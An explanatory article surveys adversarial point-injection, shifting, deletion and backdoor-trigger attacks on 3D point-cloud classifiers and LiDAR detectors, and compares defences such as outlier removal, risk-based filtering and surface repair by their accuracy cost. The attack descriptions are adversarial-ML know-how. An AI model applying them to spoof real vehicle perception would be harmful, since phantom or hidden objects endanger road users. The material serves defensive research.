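# Defending 3D point-cloud perception against injected points, and what the defences cost in accuracy

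## Point clouds, injected points and the measures of a defence

A point cloud is a set of 3D coordinates that describes the surfaces of an object or a scene, sometimes with the strength of the reflected light at each point. Laser scanners and depth cameras produce point clouds, and software can also sample them from a computer model of an object. Self-driving cars and robots use neural networks to recognise what a point cloud shows. An adversary can cause these networks to make mistakes by injecting points that correspond to no real surface. A few dozen well-placed injected points can make a network mistake a bottle for another object. In a traffic scan, injected points can make a network report a car on an empty stretch of road.

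Defences discard suspect points, repair the cloud, take votes over parts of it, or reject objects inconsistent with the rest of the scan. Most also lower accuracy on unattacked clouds. Weighing this loss against the protection is hard because published results often use different measures and data.

### From laser pulse to labelled object

A LiDAR sensor sends out short laser pulses and times their echoes. Light that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has travelled about 60 metres, so the surface it struck lies about 30 metres away. The direction of the pulse supplies two angles, the azimuth (left to right) and the inclination (up and down). With the range r, these fix a point:

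x = r · cos(inclination) · cos(azimuth)
y = r · cos(inclination) · sin(azimuth)
z = r · sin(inclination)

*Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) released driving scans that also give each return an intensity and an elongation, which is how far the pulse has stretched beyond its normal width. In the paper's experiments, a weak and strongly stretched return was a good sign of dust, fog or rain. Even an untouched scan therefore contains some points with no solid surface behind them, and a defence cannot assume that every odd point is an attack. The sensor infers a surface purely from light arriving at a certain moment, so an attacker with a well-timed laser can plant a point in empty air.

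A classifier is a network that takes the point cloud of a single object and outputs one label, such as "chair". A detector is a network that takes a whole scan and outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, size, heading, class and confidence score. For vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in the Waymo data, a reported box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with a box that a human annotator drew. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises the curve of precision against recall in one number, and mean average precision (mAP) averages that number over classes.

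A classifier starts from a real object, so injected points can only change that object's label. An attack on a detector can make it report an object that does not exist, called a phantom object, which lowers precision, or miss a real object, which lowers recall.

### Why a few points can decide the answer

The points of a cloud have no natural order, and a network should give the same answer however a file happens to list them. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, found a simple way to guarantee this. PointNet passes every point separately through the same small network h, which turns the three coordinates into a list of K numbers, or channels. For each channel it then keeps only the largest value that any point produced, a step called max pooling, and a second network γ classifies the object from those K maxima:

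f(X) = γ( max over x in X of h(x) )

Suppose that in one channel the 1,024 points of a bottle produce values between 0.1 and 0.9, with an average of 0.5. An attacker adds one point that produces 1.5. With max pooling, the channel's value becomes 1.5 and the original 1,024 points have no influence on it. If the network averaged the values instead, the added point would change the channel's value by only about 0.001. Designers still have a reason to prefer max pooling, because Qi and colleagues measured 87.1% accuracy with it and 83.8% with averaging on the same task.

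They also proved a theorem that shows which changes to a cloud can alter the output. Every cloud has a critical set of at most K points that produce all the maxima by themselves. It also has an upper-bound shape, the largest cloud that leaves the maxima unchanged. Any cloud that contains the critical set and stays inside the upper-bound shape gets exactly the same output. An attacker therefore has to disturb critical points or add points outside the upper-bound shape to change the answer. K is commonly 1,024, so in a cloud of 1,024 points the bound alone doesn't rule out every point being critical. In practice, the critical points form a sparse skeleton of the object.

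The same property makes PointNet robust to accidental changes in the point cloud. When Qi and colleagues deleted half the points at random, accuracy fell by only 3.8 percentage points, since enough of the skeleton usually survived. A network trained on data with outliers stayed above 80% accuracy even when a fifth of the points were outliers. Neither result is much evidence of how PointNet handles points placed on purpose.

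Two later classifiers appear in most of the defence literature. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) applies small PointNets to overlapping neighbourhoods, then to groups of neighbourhoods, until it has summarised the whole shape, which lets it pick up local detail that a single global maximum loses. *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced DGCNN, which links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and computes features from the differences between them. DGCNN recomputes these links at every layer from its latest features, so distant but similar parts, such as two wings, can become neighbours. All three networks use max pooling, and on the standard benchmark PointNet scores 89.2%, PointNet++ 90.7% and DGCNN 92.9%.

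### The test data

That benchmark is ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-drawn objects in 40 categories, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Researchers usually sample 1,024 points evenly from each object's surface and scale the cloud to a standard size. One percentage point on the test set is about 25 objects, so a gap of 0.2 percentage points between two defences is about five objects.

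ModelNet40 objects are complete and free of noise, which real scans never are. *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification* (Uy, Pham and colleagues, 2019) introduced a harder test, ScanObjectNN, built from scans of indoor rooms. It has 2,902 objects in 15 categories, with holes and uneven density, and its harder versions add bits of background and badly placed crops. All six classifiers tested scored below 50% on it after training on ModelNet40, even on only the shared categories and with the background removed. PointNet trained on the scans themselves reached 79.2% on the cleanest version and 68.2% on the hardest. Irregular points are easy to find in evenly sampled computer models, so if a defence looks for such points, a good result on ModelNet40 alone is weak evidence that it works on scanned objects.

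For detection, the Waymo Open Dataset of Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues contains 1,150 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View. Five LiDAR sensors supply an average of 177,000 points a frame, and annotators drew about 12 million 3D boxes. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on these scenes, injects between 100 and 1,000 points. A hundred extra points would enlarge a ModelNet40 cloud by a tenth, but a thousand make up about 0.6% of a Waymo frame, so the numbers of injected points in the two settings are hard to compare. In a driving scene, the important measure is the density of fake points at one spot.

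### Adding, shifting and deleting

Attackers can add points, shift existing ones or delete them. Added points may be scattered singly, form compact clusters or imitate whole small objects.

*Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018) was the first paper to work out in detail how to attack PointNet by adding points, and most defence papers still test against its methods. The attack places points by minimising a weighted sum of two terms. The first measures how far the network is from giving the label the attacker wants, and drops to zero once that label scores highest. The second measures how conspicuous the change is, for instance by the distance from each added point to the original surface. The new points start on top of critical points, and the optimiser moves them step by step to reduce the sum. Points that have hardly moved by the end do not count as added.

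Xiang and colleagues ran 2,250 attacks on ModelNet40 objects, each aimed at a particular wrong label. Adding individual points worked every time and took an average of 51 or 88 points, depending on the distance measure. Adding three clusters of points worked in 99.3% of attacks, and adding one cluster worked in 78.8%. Adding three miniature airplanes beside the object worked in 97.3% of attacks, and adding one worked in 54.6%. They made these changes only in the data and left open how anyone would produce such points physically.

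Some networks are more vulnerable than others. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *APC*, a paper on a learned repair module, ran these attacks against undefended classifiers, aiming only to cause a wrong label. Adding single points cut accuracy from 87.6% to 0.0% on PointNet and from 90.1% to 6.7% on DGCNN, but only from 89.1% to 84.4% on PointNet++. Adding clusters cut PointNet++ to 15.6%. Its resistance to single points probably comes partly from its local grouping, and may also come partly from the attack's inventors having designed it around PointNet. High accuracy against single points on PointNet++ is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, because the network loses little accuracy without one.

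Shifting attacks move existing points, often all of them by a little, but some move only a few. In *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020), PointNet misclassifies a cloud of 1,024 points after the attack moves 15 of them. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions*, consider shifting points more powerful than adding or deleting them, and harder to detect. They cap each shift at 0.05 along each axis in a cube of side 2, which is about the limit at which people still recognise the object, and cap added or deleted points at 100.

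Deletion attacks remove real points. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much the true class's score would fall if each critical point were replaced by the runner-up in each of its channels. The attack deletes the most important point, recalculates, and repeats. For driving, *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) describes hiding a real object as more dangerous than creating a phantom one, because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision. Defences that only discard points cannot restore deleted ones, so a study of injected points covers only part of the threat.

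Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network and its trained parameters, and can calculate exactly how each coordinate affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have these and might instead craft the cloud on a substitute network, hoping that it also works on the real one. The attacker wants one particular wrong label in a targeted attack and any wrong label in an untargeted one. Jung and colleagues test with untargeted white-box attacks because they consider these the hardest to defend against. That holds if the attacker also has access to the defence, but many studies give the attacker only the classifier. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called adaptive, and it can be much stronger.

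Besides treating the input, a defender can change the network. Adversarial training does this by adding attacked clouds with their correct labels to the training data, so that the network learns to classify them properly.

### What the measures count

A defence should classify attacked clouds correctly with little loss of accuracy on clean ones, a goal that *DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) states and most later work shares. Evaluating a defence therefore requires at least two numbers, one for attacked clouds and one for clean clouds.

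Clean accuracy is accuracy on unattacked inputs, and adversarial accuracy is accuracy on attacked ones. Clean loss is the number of percentage points by which a defence lowers clean accuracy. In tests by Jung and colleagues, a filter that drops points unusually far from their neighbours lowered PointNet's clean accuracy on ModelNet40 from 87.6% to 86.3%, a clean loss of 1.3 points. Against attacks that add a single point, it raised adversarial accuracy from 0.0% to 80.9%. Clean loss can be negative. With Jung and colleagues' own module, clean accuracy on ScanObjectNN was 80.6%, compared with 80.4% without it, a clean loss of −0.2 points.

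Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that achieve their stated goal, and most of the confusion comes from that goal. Take 100 clouds of chairs, all of which the network classifies correctly before the attack. An attacker wants it to output "toilet". The figures here are invented:

| | Output "toilet" | Another wrong label | Output "chair" | Targeted ASR | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
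| No defence | 95 | 3 | 2 | 95% | 2% |
| Defence A | 5 | 60 | 35 | 5% | 35% |
| Defence B | 15 | 5 | 80 | 15% | 80% |

Defence A looks three times as good as defence B by targeted ASR, but it misclassifies 65 chairs, compared with only 20 for B. Defence A has mostly replaced the attacker's chosen mistake with other mistakes, which is of little help when a robot needs to identify what is in front of it.

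Something similar happens in real data. When Xiang and colleagues tested their attacked clouds on other networks, the clouds hardly ever produced the target label but still caused many errors. With three clusters, 48.3% succeeded as untargeted attacks on a PointNet that differed from the attacked one only in its random starting weights. Reporting only targeted ASR would have made this second network look almost immune.

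For untargeted attacks, adversarial accuracy can be calculated from the attack success rate (ASR), but the calculation depends on which clouds the ASR covers. Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, attacked only clouds that the network had classified correctly, about 90% of ModelNet40. Their strongest attack on PointNet succeeded on 90.1% of those. If the clouds that were already misclassified stay misclassified, adversarial accuracy is clean accuracy times (1 − ASR), or about 9%. A study that divides by all test clouds and counts every wrong answer as a success would report an ASR of about 91% here. The difference between the two ASRs is small in this case but grows as clean accuracy falls, and clean accuracy on scanned objects is often below 80%.

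In driving scenes the stated goal changes again. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) reports an ASR of 85.5%, meaning that the perception system detected a phantom vehicle or pedestrian in 342 of 400 attempts. Empty road has no correct label to recover, so adversarial accuracy as defined for classifiers does not apply. A defence can reduce this ASR to zero by rejecting every doubtful box, including those around real pedestrians, and only recall or mAP on ordinary scans will reveal the missed detections.

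## Removing points at random or by their distance from neighbours

The simplest defence is a filter, which deletes some of the points in a suspect cloud before it reaches the classifier. Filters do not require retraining the network, but they have to remove enough injected points to restore the right label while leaving enough real points to show the object.

### Random removal

Simple random sampling (SRS) drops a fixed number of points, each equally likely to be chosen, and passes the rest to the classifier. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023), a survey, describes it as crude but very fast and gives 500 as the usual number of points dropped. Dropping 500 points from a 1,024-point cloud leaves 524.

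SRS makes no attempt to find injected points, and it rarely removes all of them. If ten of the 1,024 points are injected, the chance that all ten are among the 500 dropped is

(500/1024) · (499/1023) · … · (491/1015) ≈ 0.0007

or once in about 1,400 clouds. On average, five of the ten stay in.

The filter can still work, because injected points depend on each other. An attack like that of Xiang and colleagues optimises all its points together and keeps the change as small as it can, so the finished cloud tends to lie just past the network's decision boundary. If each of ten injected points adds one unit to the wrong label's score and the attack needs nine units, it survives SRS in only about 1% of cases, because at least nine of the points must remain. Real contributions are unequal and don't simply add up, but losing a few points can still undo the attack. The real object usually remains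 recognisable, since PointNet loses little accuracy when half of a cloud is removed at random.

The only setting in SRS is the number of points to drop. When Zhou and colleagues increased it, clean accuracy fell steadily. Accuracy on clouds with shifted points rose to a peak of 65.1% and then fell, because too much of the shape was lost. They also trained a PointNet that randomly drops half of its points just before max pooling, and attacked that network directly. Its accuracy was 0% against both shifted and added points. Random dropping gave no protection here when it was part of the network under attack, so the good results for SRS probably depend largely on attackers not accounting for it.

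Zhang and colleagues used random sampling to detect attacks instead of undoing them. Their method classifies many random samples of the same cloud and measures how much the class scores vary. Scores tend to vary more for attacked clouds, so the method rejects any cloud whose variance is above a threshold. At a threshold that rejects 5% of correctly classified clean clouds, it caught 93% of successful attacks that added 32 points. But the attack was weak, lowering PointNet's accuracy only from 89.2% to about 84%, so rejecting that many clean clouds is a large loss for the protection gained.

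### Removing isolated points

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) uses the spacing of the points. Roboticists devised it to clean up scanner noise, and it has three steps:

1. For each point, find the k nearest neighbours and average the distances to them.
2. Compute the mean and the standard deviation of these averages over the whole cloud.
3. Drop every point whose average exceeds the mean plus α standard deviations.

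Zhou and colleagues write that they remove points that are either too close to their neighbours or too far from them, but their formula and algorithm remove only those that are too far.

If the points in a cloud have average neighbour distances with a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.01, setting α = 1.1 gives a threshold of 0.04 + 1.1 × 0.01 = 0.051. SOR then drops an isolated injected point with an average distance of 0.12, but keeps a tight cluster of injected points spaced 0.02 apart, because the nearest neighbours of each injected point are other injected points.

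k determines how large a cluster must be to pass. With k = 2, three points close together are enough. With k = 50, each point in a cluster of 32 has only 31 neighbours inside the cluster, so at least 19 of its 50 nearest neighbours lie outside it and raise its average distance. A large k also makes thin parts of the real object, such as chair legs, look more isolated than they are. α determines how far above the mean a point's average distance may be, and a lower α removes more points.

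Zhou and colleagues chose k = 2 and α = 1.1, and Jung and colleagues still used these values in 2026. Users who only want to clean up a scan often choose quite different values. Point Cloud Library is a widely used toolkit, and its tutorial *Removing outliers using a StatisticalOutlierRemoval filter* uses k = 50 and α = 1. Open3D's *Point cloud outlier removal* uses k = 20 and α = 2.

SOR sets its threshold from each cloud's own distances, so it removes points from clean clouds too. If the average distances followed a normal distribution, about 14% of them, or 139 points out of 1,024, would exceed the mean by more than 1.1 standard deviations. With α = 2, the loss would be about 2%, or 23 points. Real distances are not exactly normal, so the share varies with the shape. Running SOR again on the remaining points would produce a tighter threshold and usually remove more.

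Injected points also shift a relative threshold. Suppose an attacker adds 100 points to the cloud above, each with an average distance of 0.12. The mean rises to 0.047 and the standard deviation to 0.025, so the threshold rises from 0.051 to 0.074. SOR still removes these 100 points, but it now keeps another fake point at 0.07 that it would have removed before.

Radius outlier removal avoids this problem with a fixed rule. As Point Cloud Library defines it, the filter drops any point with too few neighbours within a set radius. *PointCVaR* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a more elaborate filter, sets the radius to 0.1 and the minimum to four neighbours. A dense clean cloud can pass this test without losing any points, but so can a clump of five injected points. The radius also has to suit the spacing of the data. In a LiDAR scan, gaps between points on a surface grow with distance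 from the sensor, so a radius that suits nearby objects could erase distant ones.

Li and colleagues compared radius removal and SOR on clouds with random points scattered around the object. On PointNet, accuracy was 82.1% with radius removal and 72.3% with SOR, as expected if the scattered points had raised SOR's threshold. But on three other networks, accuracy was 3 to 6 percentage points higher with SOR. SOR also did better on PointNet against optimised added points. When the attack limited the largest distance from the surface, accuracy was 82.7% with SOR and 74.5% with radius removal.

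### How SRS and SOR performed

The comparison that established both filters as baselines is that of Zhou and colleagues on PointNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ModelNet40:

| Input | No defence | SRS | SOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.3 | 83.0 | 86.5 |
| Shifted points | 0.7 | 64.7 | 81.4 |
| Added points, Hausdorff distance | 12.7 | 58.8 | 59.8 |
| Added points, Chamfer distance | 11.8 | 59.5 | 59.1 |
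| Three added clusters | 0.7 | 92.0 | not reported |
| Three added objects | 2.7 | 92.4 | not reported |
| 50 points deleted | 75.5 | 68.1 | 71.3 |
| 200 points deleted | 39.1 | 35.1 | 36.8 |

The attacks that shift or add points are targeted, and those that delete points are untargeted. In every case, the attacker knew the classifier but not the filter. The Hausdorff version of the adding attack limits the largest distance between an added point and the surface, and the Chamfer version limits the average distance.

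The two filters protected about equally well against individually added points, but SRS reduced clean accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and SOR by only 1.8. SOR was much better against shifted points. Zhou and colleagues checked 300 clouds and found that the points SOR removed usually included a higher share of adversarial points than those SRS removed. According to Xiang and colleagues, the Chamfer version of the added-point attack leaves more obvious outliers than the Hausdorff version. That should help SOR, but its accuracy was almost the same against both.

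SRS scored 92.0% against clusters but only 83.0% on clean clouds, probably because the two figures cover different objects. Xiang and colleagues tested their cluster attack on 25 objects from each of the ten largest classes, which are probably easier to recognise than the full test set. If Zhou and colleagues used the same selection, these two figures don't show how much the attack still reduced accuracy.

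Later studies found much lower accuracy for SRS against clusters on PointNet than the earlier 92%. Li and colleagues measured 45.1%, and Jung and colleagues measured 74.7%. All three results are for the same filter against the same family of attack, so accuracy must depend heavily on the choice of objects, the attacker's goal and how each team implemented the attack.

Jung and colleagues also tested SOR against untargeted attacks that added three clusters of 32 points, and it did far better than SRS. Accuracy with SRS was 74.7% on PointNet, 70.3% on PointNet++ and 66.7% on DGCNN, while with SOR it was 84.3%, 87.5% and 86.0%. This is surprising, because with k = 2 a tight cluster should pass. Perhaps their clusters were not tight. Xiang and colleagues' original attack penalises the width of each cluster, but Jung and colleagues mention only the Chamfer distance, which pulls points towards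 the surface without holding them together. In Li and colleagues' tests, accuracy with SOR was only 63.9% against clusters and 36.9% against small added objects. SOR has therefore done well only against the particular clusters in one study, and newer attacks designed to keep points close to their neighbours get past it more often.

The attacker's goal probably matters too. Against individually added points on PointNet, SRS reached 58.8% in the targeted attacks of 2018 and 81.5% in the untargeted attacks of 2026. An untargeted attack can stop at the nearest wrong label, so it needs a smaller change, which a filter can undo more easily. This suggests that untargeted attacks are the easier test, contrary to the common view, at least when the attacker ignores the filter and makes the smallest change that works.

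SOR also remained effective on real scans, where irregular spacing might have interfered with it. On the cleanest version of ScanObjectNN, PointNet with SOR classified 77.7% of clouds correctly under added points and 79.0% under clusters, close to its 80.4% on clean clouds without a filter. On the hardest version, the figures were 66.2% and 69.4%.

### Using the classifier to choose points

Unlike SRS and SOR, some filters use the network they protect to find the points that most influence its output. They calculate a gradient for each point, which measures how much the output would change if the point moved slightly. Points with large gradients are called salient.

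Liu and colleagues proposed a filter that computes the gradient of every class score with respect to each point and keeps the largest value for that point. It then drops the 100 points with the highest values. The filter relies on what they call a "crude assumption", that attacked points have large gradients. Max pooling partly supports this assumption, because a point that supplies none of the maxima has a gradient of zero, so a gradient-based attack cannot use it. Once the filter has dropped the points with large gradients, the maxima come from points that the attack never touched, which still trace the object's shape.

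They compared salient-point removal with outlier removal, using k = 10 and α = 1, on a PointNet trained on 16 easily distinguished classes. All the attacks were untargeted and shifted existing points, so the results don't show how the filter handles added points. The strongest attack caused errors on 74.2% of the clouds that the network had classified correctly. Salient-point removal cut this to 19.9%, and outlier removal to 16.2%. Outlier removal protected better against most of the attacks, but it caused errors on 2.6% of clean clouds, compared with 0.7% for salient-point removal.

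The filter's small loss of accuracy on clean clouds is surprising, because salient points in a clean cloud are important parts of the real object. When Zhang and colleagues attacked PointNet by deleting 100 important points, accuracy fell from 89.2% to 69.3%. Some of the difference arises because the 16 classes used by Liu and colleagues are easier than the full 40. The ranking also contributes, because the filter, unlike the attack, doesn't recalculate after each deletion and ranks points by their effect on any label, not just the true one. A more precise filter of this kind could behave more like the attack and lose more accuracy on clean clouds.

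Li and colleagues developed the idea further with risk-optimised removal, which works as follows:

1. Pass the cloud through the trained classifier and compute a score. The score combines the classification loss for the predicted label with a measure of how unevenly the points are spaced.
2. For each point, measure how strongly the score depends on the point's coordinates and on its features inside the network. The average of these values, after scaling, is the point's risk.
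3. Remove the points that contribute most to the tail of the risk distribution, while keeping a set share of the cloud.

They borrowed the measure for the third step from finance. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average risk among the worst cases, for instance the worst 1%. If 95 of 100 points have a risk of 0.1 and five have a risk of 2, the average over the worst 5% is 2, and removing those five points lowers it to 0.1. They first state the choice of points as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, but in practice they use a quick approximation, sorting the points by risk and dropping the riskiest.

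The one-pass version drops 8% of the cloud. The 20-pass version drops 5% in total, two or three points at a time, and recalculates the risks after each pass. Its advantage is clearest against backdoor attacks, where someone tampers with the training data so that the network gives a chosen label whenever a trigger is present, here a small sphere of points in a fixed place. The sphere's points are so close together that they are nearly interchangeable. Under max pooling, a few of them can supply the maxima while the rest have no gradient and look harmless, until a pass removes those few and others supply the maxima instead.

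The table gives PointNet's accuracy in per cent on ModelNet40, as Li and colleagues measured it:

| Input | No defence | SRS | SOR | Risk, 1 pass | Risk, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random points around the object | 5.4 | 8.4 | 72.3 | 82.4 | 88.0 |
| Random points near the surface | 52.6 | 52.6 | 65.7 | 63.9 | 70.0 |
| Added points, Hausdorff | 0.9 | 73.7 | 82.7 | 86.2 | 84.0 |
| Added points, Chamfer | 2.4 | 77.9 | 84.9 | 88.7 | 85.3 |
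| Added clusters | 0.3 | 45.1 | 63.9 | 63.9 | 67.8 |
| Added objects | 0.4 | 30.1 | 36.9 | 48.9 | 62.8 |
| Backdoor, altered training labels | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 85.7 |
| Backdoor, correct training labels | 39.2 | 36.8 | 37.3 | 39.6 | 78.3 |

SRS is limited against random points added around the object because it leaves about half of them in place, and each one can distort PointNet's maxima by itself. An optimised attack, by contrast, depends on the combined effect of its points. The backdoor trigger survives SRS for a similar reason to the random points, at least on PointNet. On DGCNN, SRS raised accuracy under the backdoor with altered labels from 4.1% to 61.4%, compared with 14.6% for SOR.

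Against the same backdoor on PointNet, increasing the number of passes from five to 20 raised accuracy from 35.8% to 85.7%. On clean clouds, the extra passes lowered accuracy from 88.5% with one pass to about 85% with 20, even though the 20-pass version removes fewer points. Li and colleagues suspect that this version removes salient points of the real object. This fits the comparison with deletion attacks, since recalculating after each step makes the filter better at finding the points that matter, including real ones.

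Both versions remove a fixed share of the cloud whether or not anyone has attacked it. If an attacker adds 100 points to a cloud of 1,024, the fake points make up 8.9% of the result. The 20-pass version removes only 5%, so even with a perfect ranking it would leave more than 40 fake points. The filter also needs access to the network's gradients, unlike SRS and SOR. The one-pass version runs about as fast as SOR, and running time grows in proportion to the number of passes.

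A newer comparison, *PWAVEP* (2026), supports risk-optimised removal but suggests that deletion has limits. It tested filters on ModelNet40 with four networks and five recent attacks that shift points almost invisibly. Risk-optimised removal beat SOR in all 20 combinations of network and attack, and SOR beat radius removal in 18. But the paper's own method, which deletes only the most suspicious 1% of points and smooths the next 9%, beat risk-optimised removal in all 20, by 0.3 to 11.9 percentage points. Deleting a shifted point removes the distortion but leaves a gap where the real point used to be, which doesn't happen when an added point is deleted. Against added points, the method's lead over risk-optimised removal was only about 3 percentage points on DGCNN and 2.5 on PointNet.

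### When removal makes things worse

Filters can do harm when the attacker has deleted points, because they remove more points from a shape that already has holes. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, SRS and SOR both lowered accuracy at every level of deletion. With 50 points missing, SRS lowered it by 7.4 percentage points and SOR by 4.2.

In the 2026 tests, which deleted 200 points, only SRS lowered accuracy on ModelNet40, from 36.1% to 34.6% on PointNet, from 58.8% to 54.4% on PointNet++ and from 58.1% to 24.4% on DGCNN. SOR raised accuracy by 1.7 to 4.5 percentage points. The 2018 results differ, so it is uncertain whether SOR helps or harms here, though its effect is small in both studies. SRS harms DGCNN much more clearly, including on scanned objects, where accuracy fell from 62.8% to 44.7%. DGCNN relies on each point's nearest neighbours, and dropping half the cloud changes nearly all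 of these neighbourhoods. Even on clean ModelNet40 clouds, SRS lowers DGCNN's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points.

Risk-optimised removal seems less harmful in this respect. When Li and colleagues applied the one-pass version before an adversarially trained PointNet, accuracy stayed at 80.3% under point deletion and rose from 3.8% to 88.9% against added points.

Filters can also lower accuracy when an attack has already failed. Zhou and colleagues crafted clouds with shifted points to fool PointNet. DGCNN classified 91.2% of them correctly without any defence but only 68.2% with SRS. When the attack added points instead, SRS lowered DGCNN's accuracy from 51.4% to 38.2% but raised that of PointNet++ from 52.9% to 59.6%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that their defences suit only attacks crafted on the network they protect. This is a serious restriction, because a defender seldom knows which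 network an attack was crafted on.

Zhou and colleagues followed statistical outlier removal (SOR) with an upsampling network that adds points to the surface to fill the gaps left by an attacker or a filter.

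## Repairing the cloud after removal

The gaps that filters and deletion attacks leave in a cloud do the most harm to networks that rely on local neighbourhoods, such as DGCNN. *IF-Defense* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2020) randomly dropped 600 of the 1,024 points from clean ModelNet40 clouds. PointNet's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 81.8%, and DGCNN's from 91.5% to 62.4%. With 800 points missing, DGCNN's accuracy was only 16.6%. Repairing the clouds with the paper's method raised DGCNN's accuracy to 86.1% with 600 points missing and 81.1% with 800 missing.

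Repair methods add or move points until the cloud covers the object again. They rely on what Zhou and colleagues call the manifold assumption. Most arrangements of 1,024 points don't resemble any real object, and those that do form a small, smooth family, the manifold. An attack pushes a cloud slightly out of this family, so moving it back to the nearest member should restore the right label. Nobody can describe the family exactly, so each method approximates it, for example with a learned surface or a smoothness rule, and tends to fail where the approximation is poor.

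### Adding points with an upsampler

DUP-Net, the method of Zhou and colleagues, works in three steps:

1. SOR removes isolated points.
2. PU-Net, a network trained to make sparse clouds denser, outputs two or four points for each point it receives.
3. The classifier labels the denser cloud.

PU-Net's training penalises output points that lie far from the original surface or too close together. One version trained on only 60 computer models of 3D shapes still helped on ModelNet40. Wu and colleagues later trained PU-Net on two larger collections and saw no improvement, which they attributed to the network's limited capacity.

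DUP-Net assumes that the points left after SOR lie on the real surface and cover every part of it. If an injected cluster survives SOR, the upsampler makes it denser along with the rest of the cloud. This may be why DUP-Net reached only 68.4% against three added objects, while random sampling reached 92.4%. If the attacker has deleted a whole part, the upsampler has no nearby points to work from. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an attacker has deleted an airplane's nose, and it stays missing because the new points all lie close to the remaining ones.

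The extra density can also lower accuracy. In tests by Jung and colleagues, DGCNN's average accuracy over 11 attacks was 69.6% with SOR alone but only 42.2% with DUP-Net. DGCNN links each point to 20 neighbours, and in a cloud four times as dense, those neighbours cover a much smaller patch of surface than they did in training. RS-CNN, a classifier that takes the distances between points as an input, avoids this problem. Its accuracy against added points was 82.7% with SOR and 81.8% with DUP-Net.

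### Moving points onto a reconstructed surface

IF-Defense moves the existing points instead of adding many new ones. It uses an implicit function, a network that takes a location in space and outputs the probability that this location is inside the object. The surface lies where the probability equals a set value, here 0.2. The method has four steps:

1. SOR removes isolated points, with the same settings as in DUP-Net.
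2. An encoder network summarises the remaining points as a list of numbers, z. Together with z, the implicit function f describes a complete surface.
3. The method duplicates or drops points at random until their number matches the training data.
4. Over 200 small steps, an optimiser moves the points to reduce a loss with two terms:

loss = Σ CE( f(z, xᵢ), 0.2 ) + 500 · Σ −d · exp(−d² / 0.03²)

The first term is a cross-entropy (CE), which is smallest when the point xᵢ lies on the surface. The second term pushes apart points that are very close together. In it, d is the distance from a point to each of its five nearest neighbours. The exponential weight is 0.37 at a distance of 0.03 and only 0.02 at 0.06, so more distant neighbours have little effect.

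Point spacing matters because an attack can work without moving any points off the surface. Alonso, Li and Li (2026), in *Beyond Defenses*, hypothesise that small shifts along the surface can cause large changes inside a network, partly because networks learn to use point density as a clue to the class. A repair that only pulled points back to the surface would not undo these shifts.

Wu and colleagues also tried building a mesh from the implicit function and sampling new points from it, but this lost thin parts. One chair, for example, lost its legs, and PointNet classified it as a monitor. Moving the existing points avoids this. Where the function has missed a part, its output hardly varies from place to place, so the first term doesn't pull on the points of the chair leg and they stay in place. Injected points far from the surface probably stay in place for the same reason, unless SOR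 has removed them.

The method assumes that the object resembles the complete computer models used to train the implicit function. Those models need not come from the same collection as the object, as leaving ModelNet40 out of the training data lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. But the remaining training data, from ShapeNet, were also computer models. On the cleanest version of ScanObjectNN, Jung and colleagues measured an average adversarial accuracy of 42.2% for PointNet with IF-Defense, compared with 69.4% with SOR alone. PointNet recognised only 43.3% of unattacked scans after the repair, so the attacks were not the main cause of the low accuracy. A network trained on complete shapes probably reconstructs the wrong surface from scans with large gaps.

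*KNN-Defense* (Jamali, Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller drop on scans with PCT, an attention-based classifier. Against added points limited by the Chamfer distance, accuracy was 68.8% with SOR and 58.2% with IF-Defense. Against the kNN attack, which shifts points while keeping them close to their neighbours, accuracy was 5.3% with SOR and 53.3% with IF-Defense. A poor reconstruction can therefore be better than a filter that misses the attack.

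IF-Defense also works poorly when the attack changes the shape, because the surface it reconstructs from a deformed cloud is deformed too. Against LG-GAN, an attack in which a trained network regenerates the whole cloud, IF-Defense raised the accuracy of PointNet++ from 10.1% to only 17.5% to 21.4%, depending on the implicit function.

### Drowning the attack in noise

Diffusion models are networks that generate data by removing noise step by step. Sun, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *PointDP*, used one to repair point clouds:

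1. An encoder summarises the suspect cloud as a list of numbers.
2. The method adds random noise to all coordinates, for 10 steps of a process that takes 200 steps to run in full.
3. A network trained on clean clouds removes the noise again, guided by the summary.
4. The classifier labels the result.

The noise should be strong enough to cover the attacker's small changes but weak enough to leave the shape recognisable. PointDP deletes no points, so it has to move injected points back to the object during denoising. Against added points, average accuracy over six classifiers was 84.9% with PointDP and 29.3% without a defence. Sun and colleagues describe this attack as one of the weaker ones, and PointDP did less well against most attacks that shift points.

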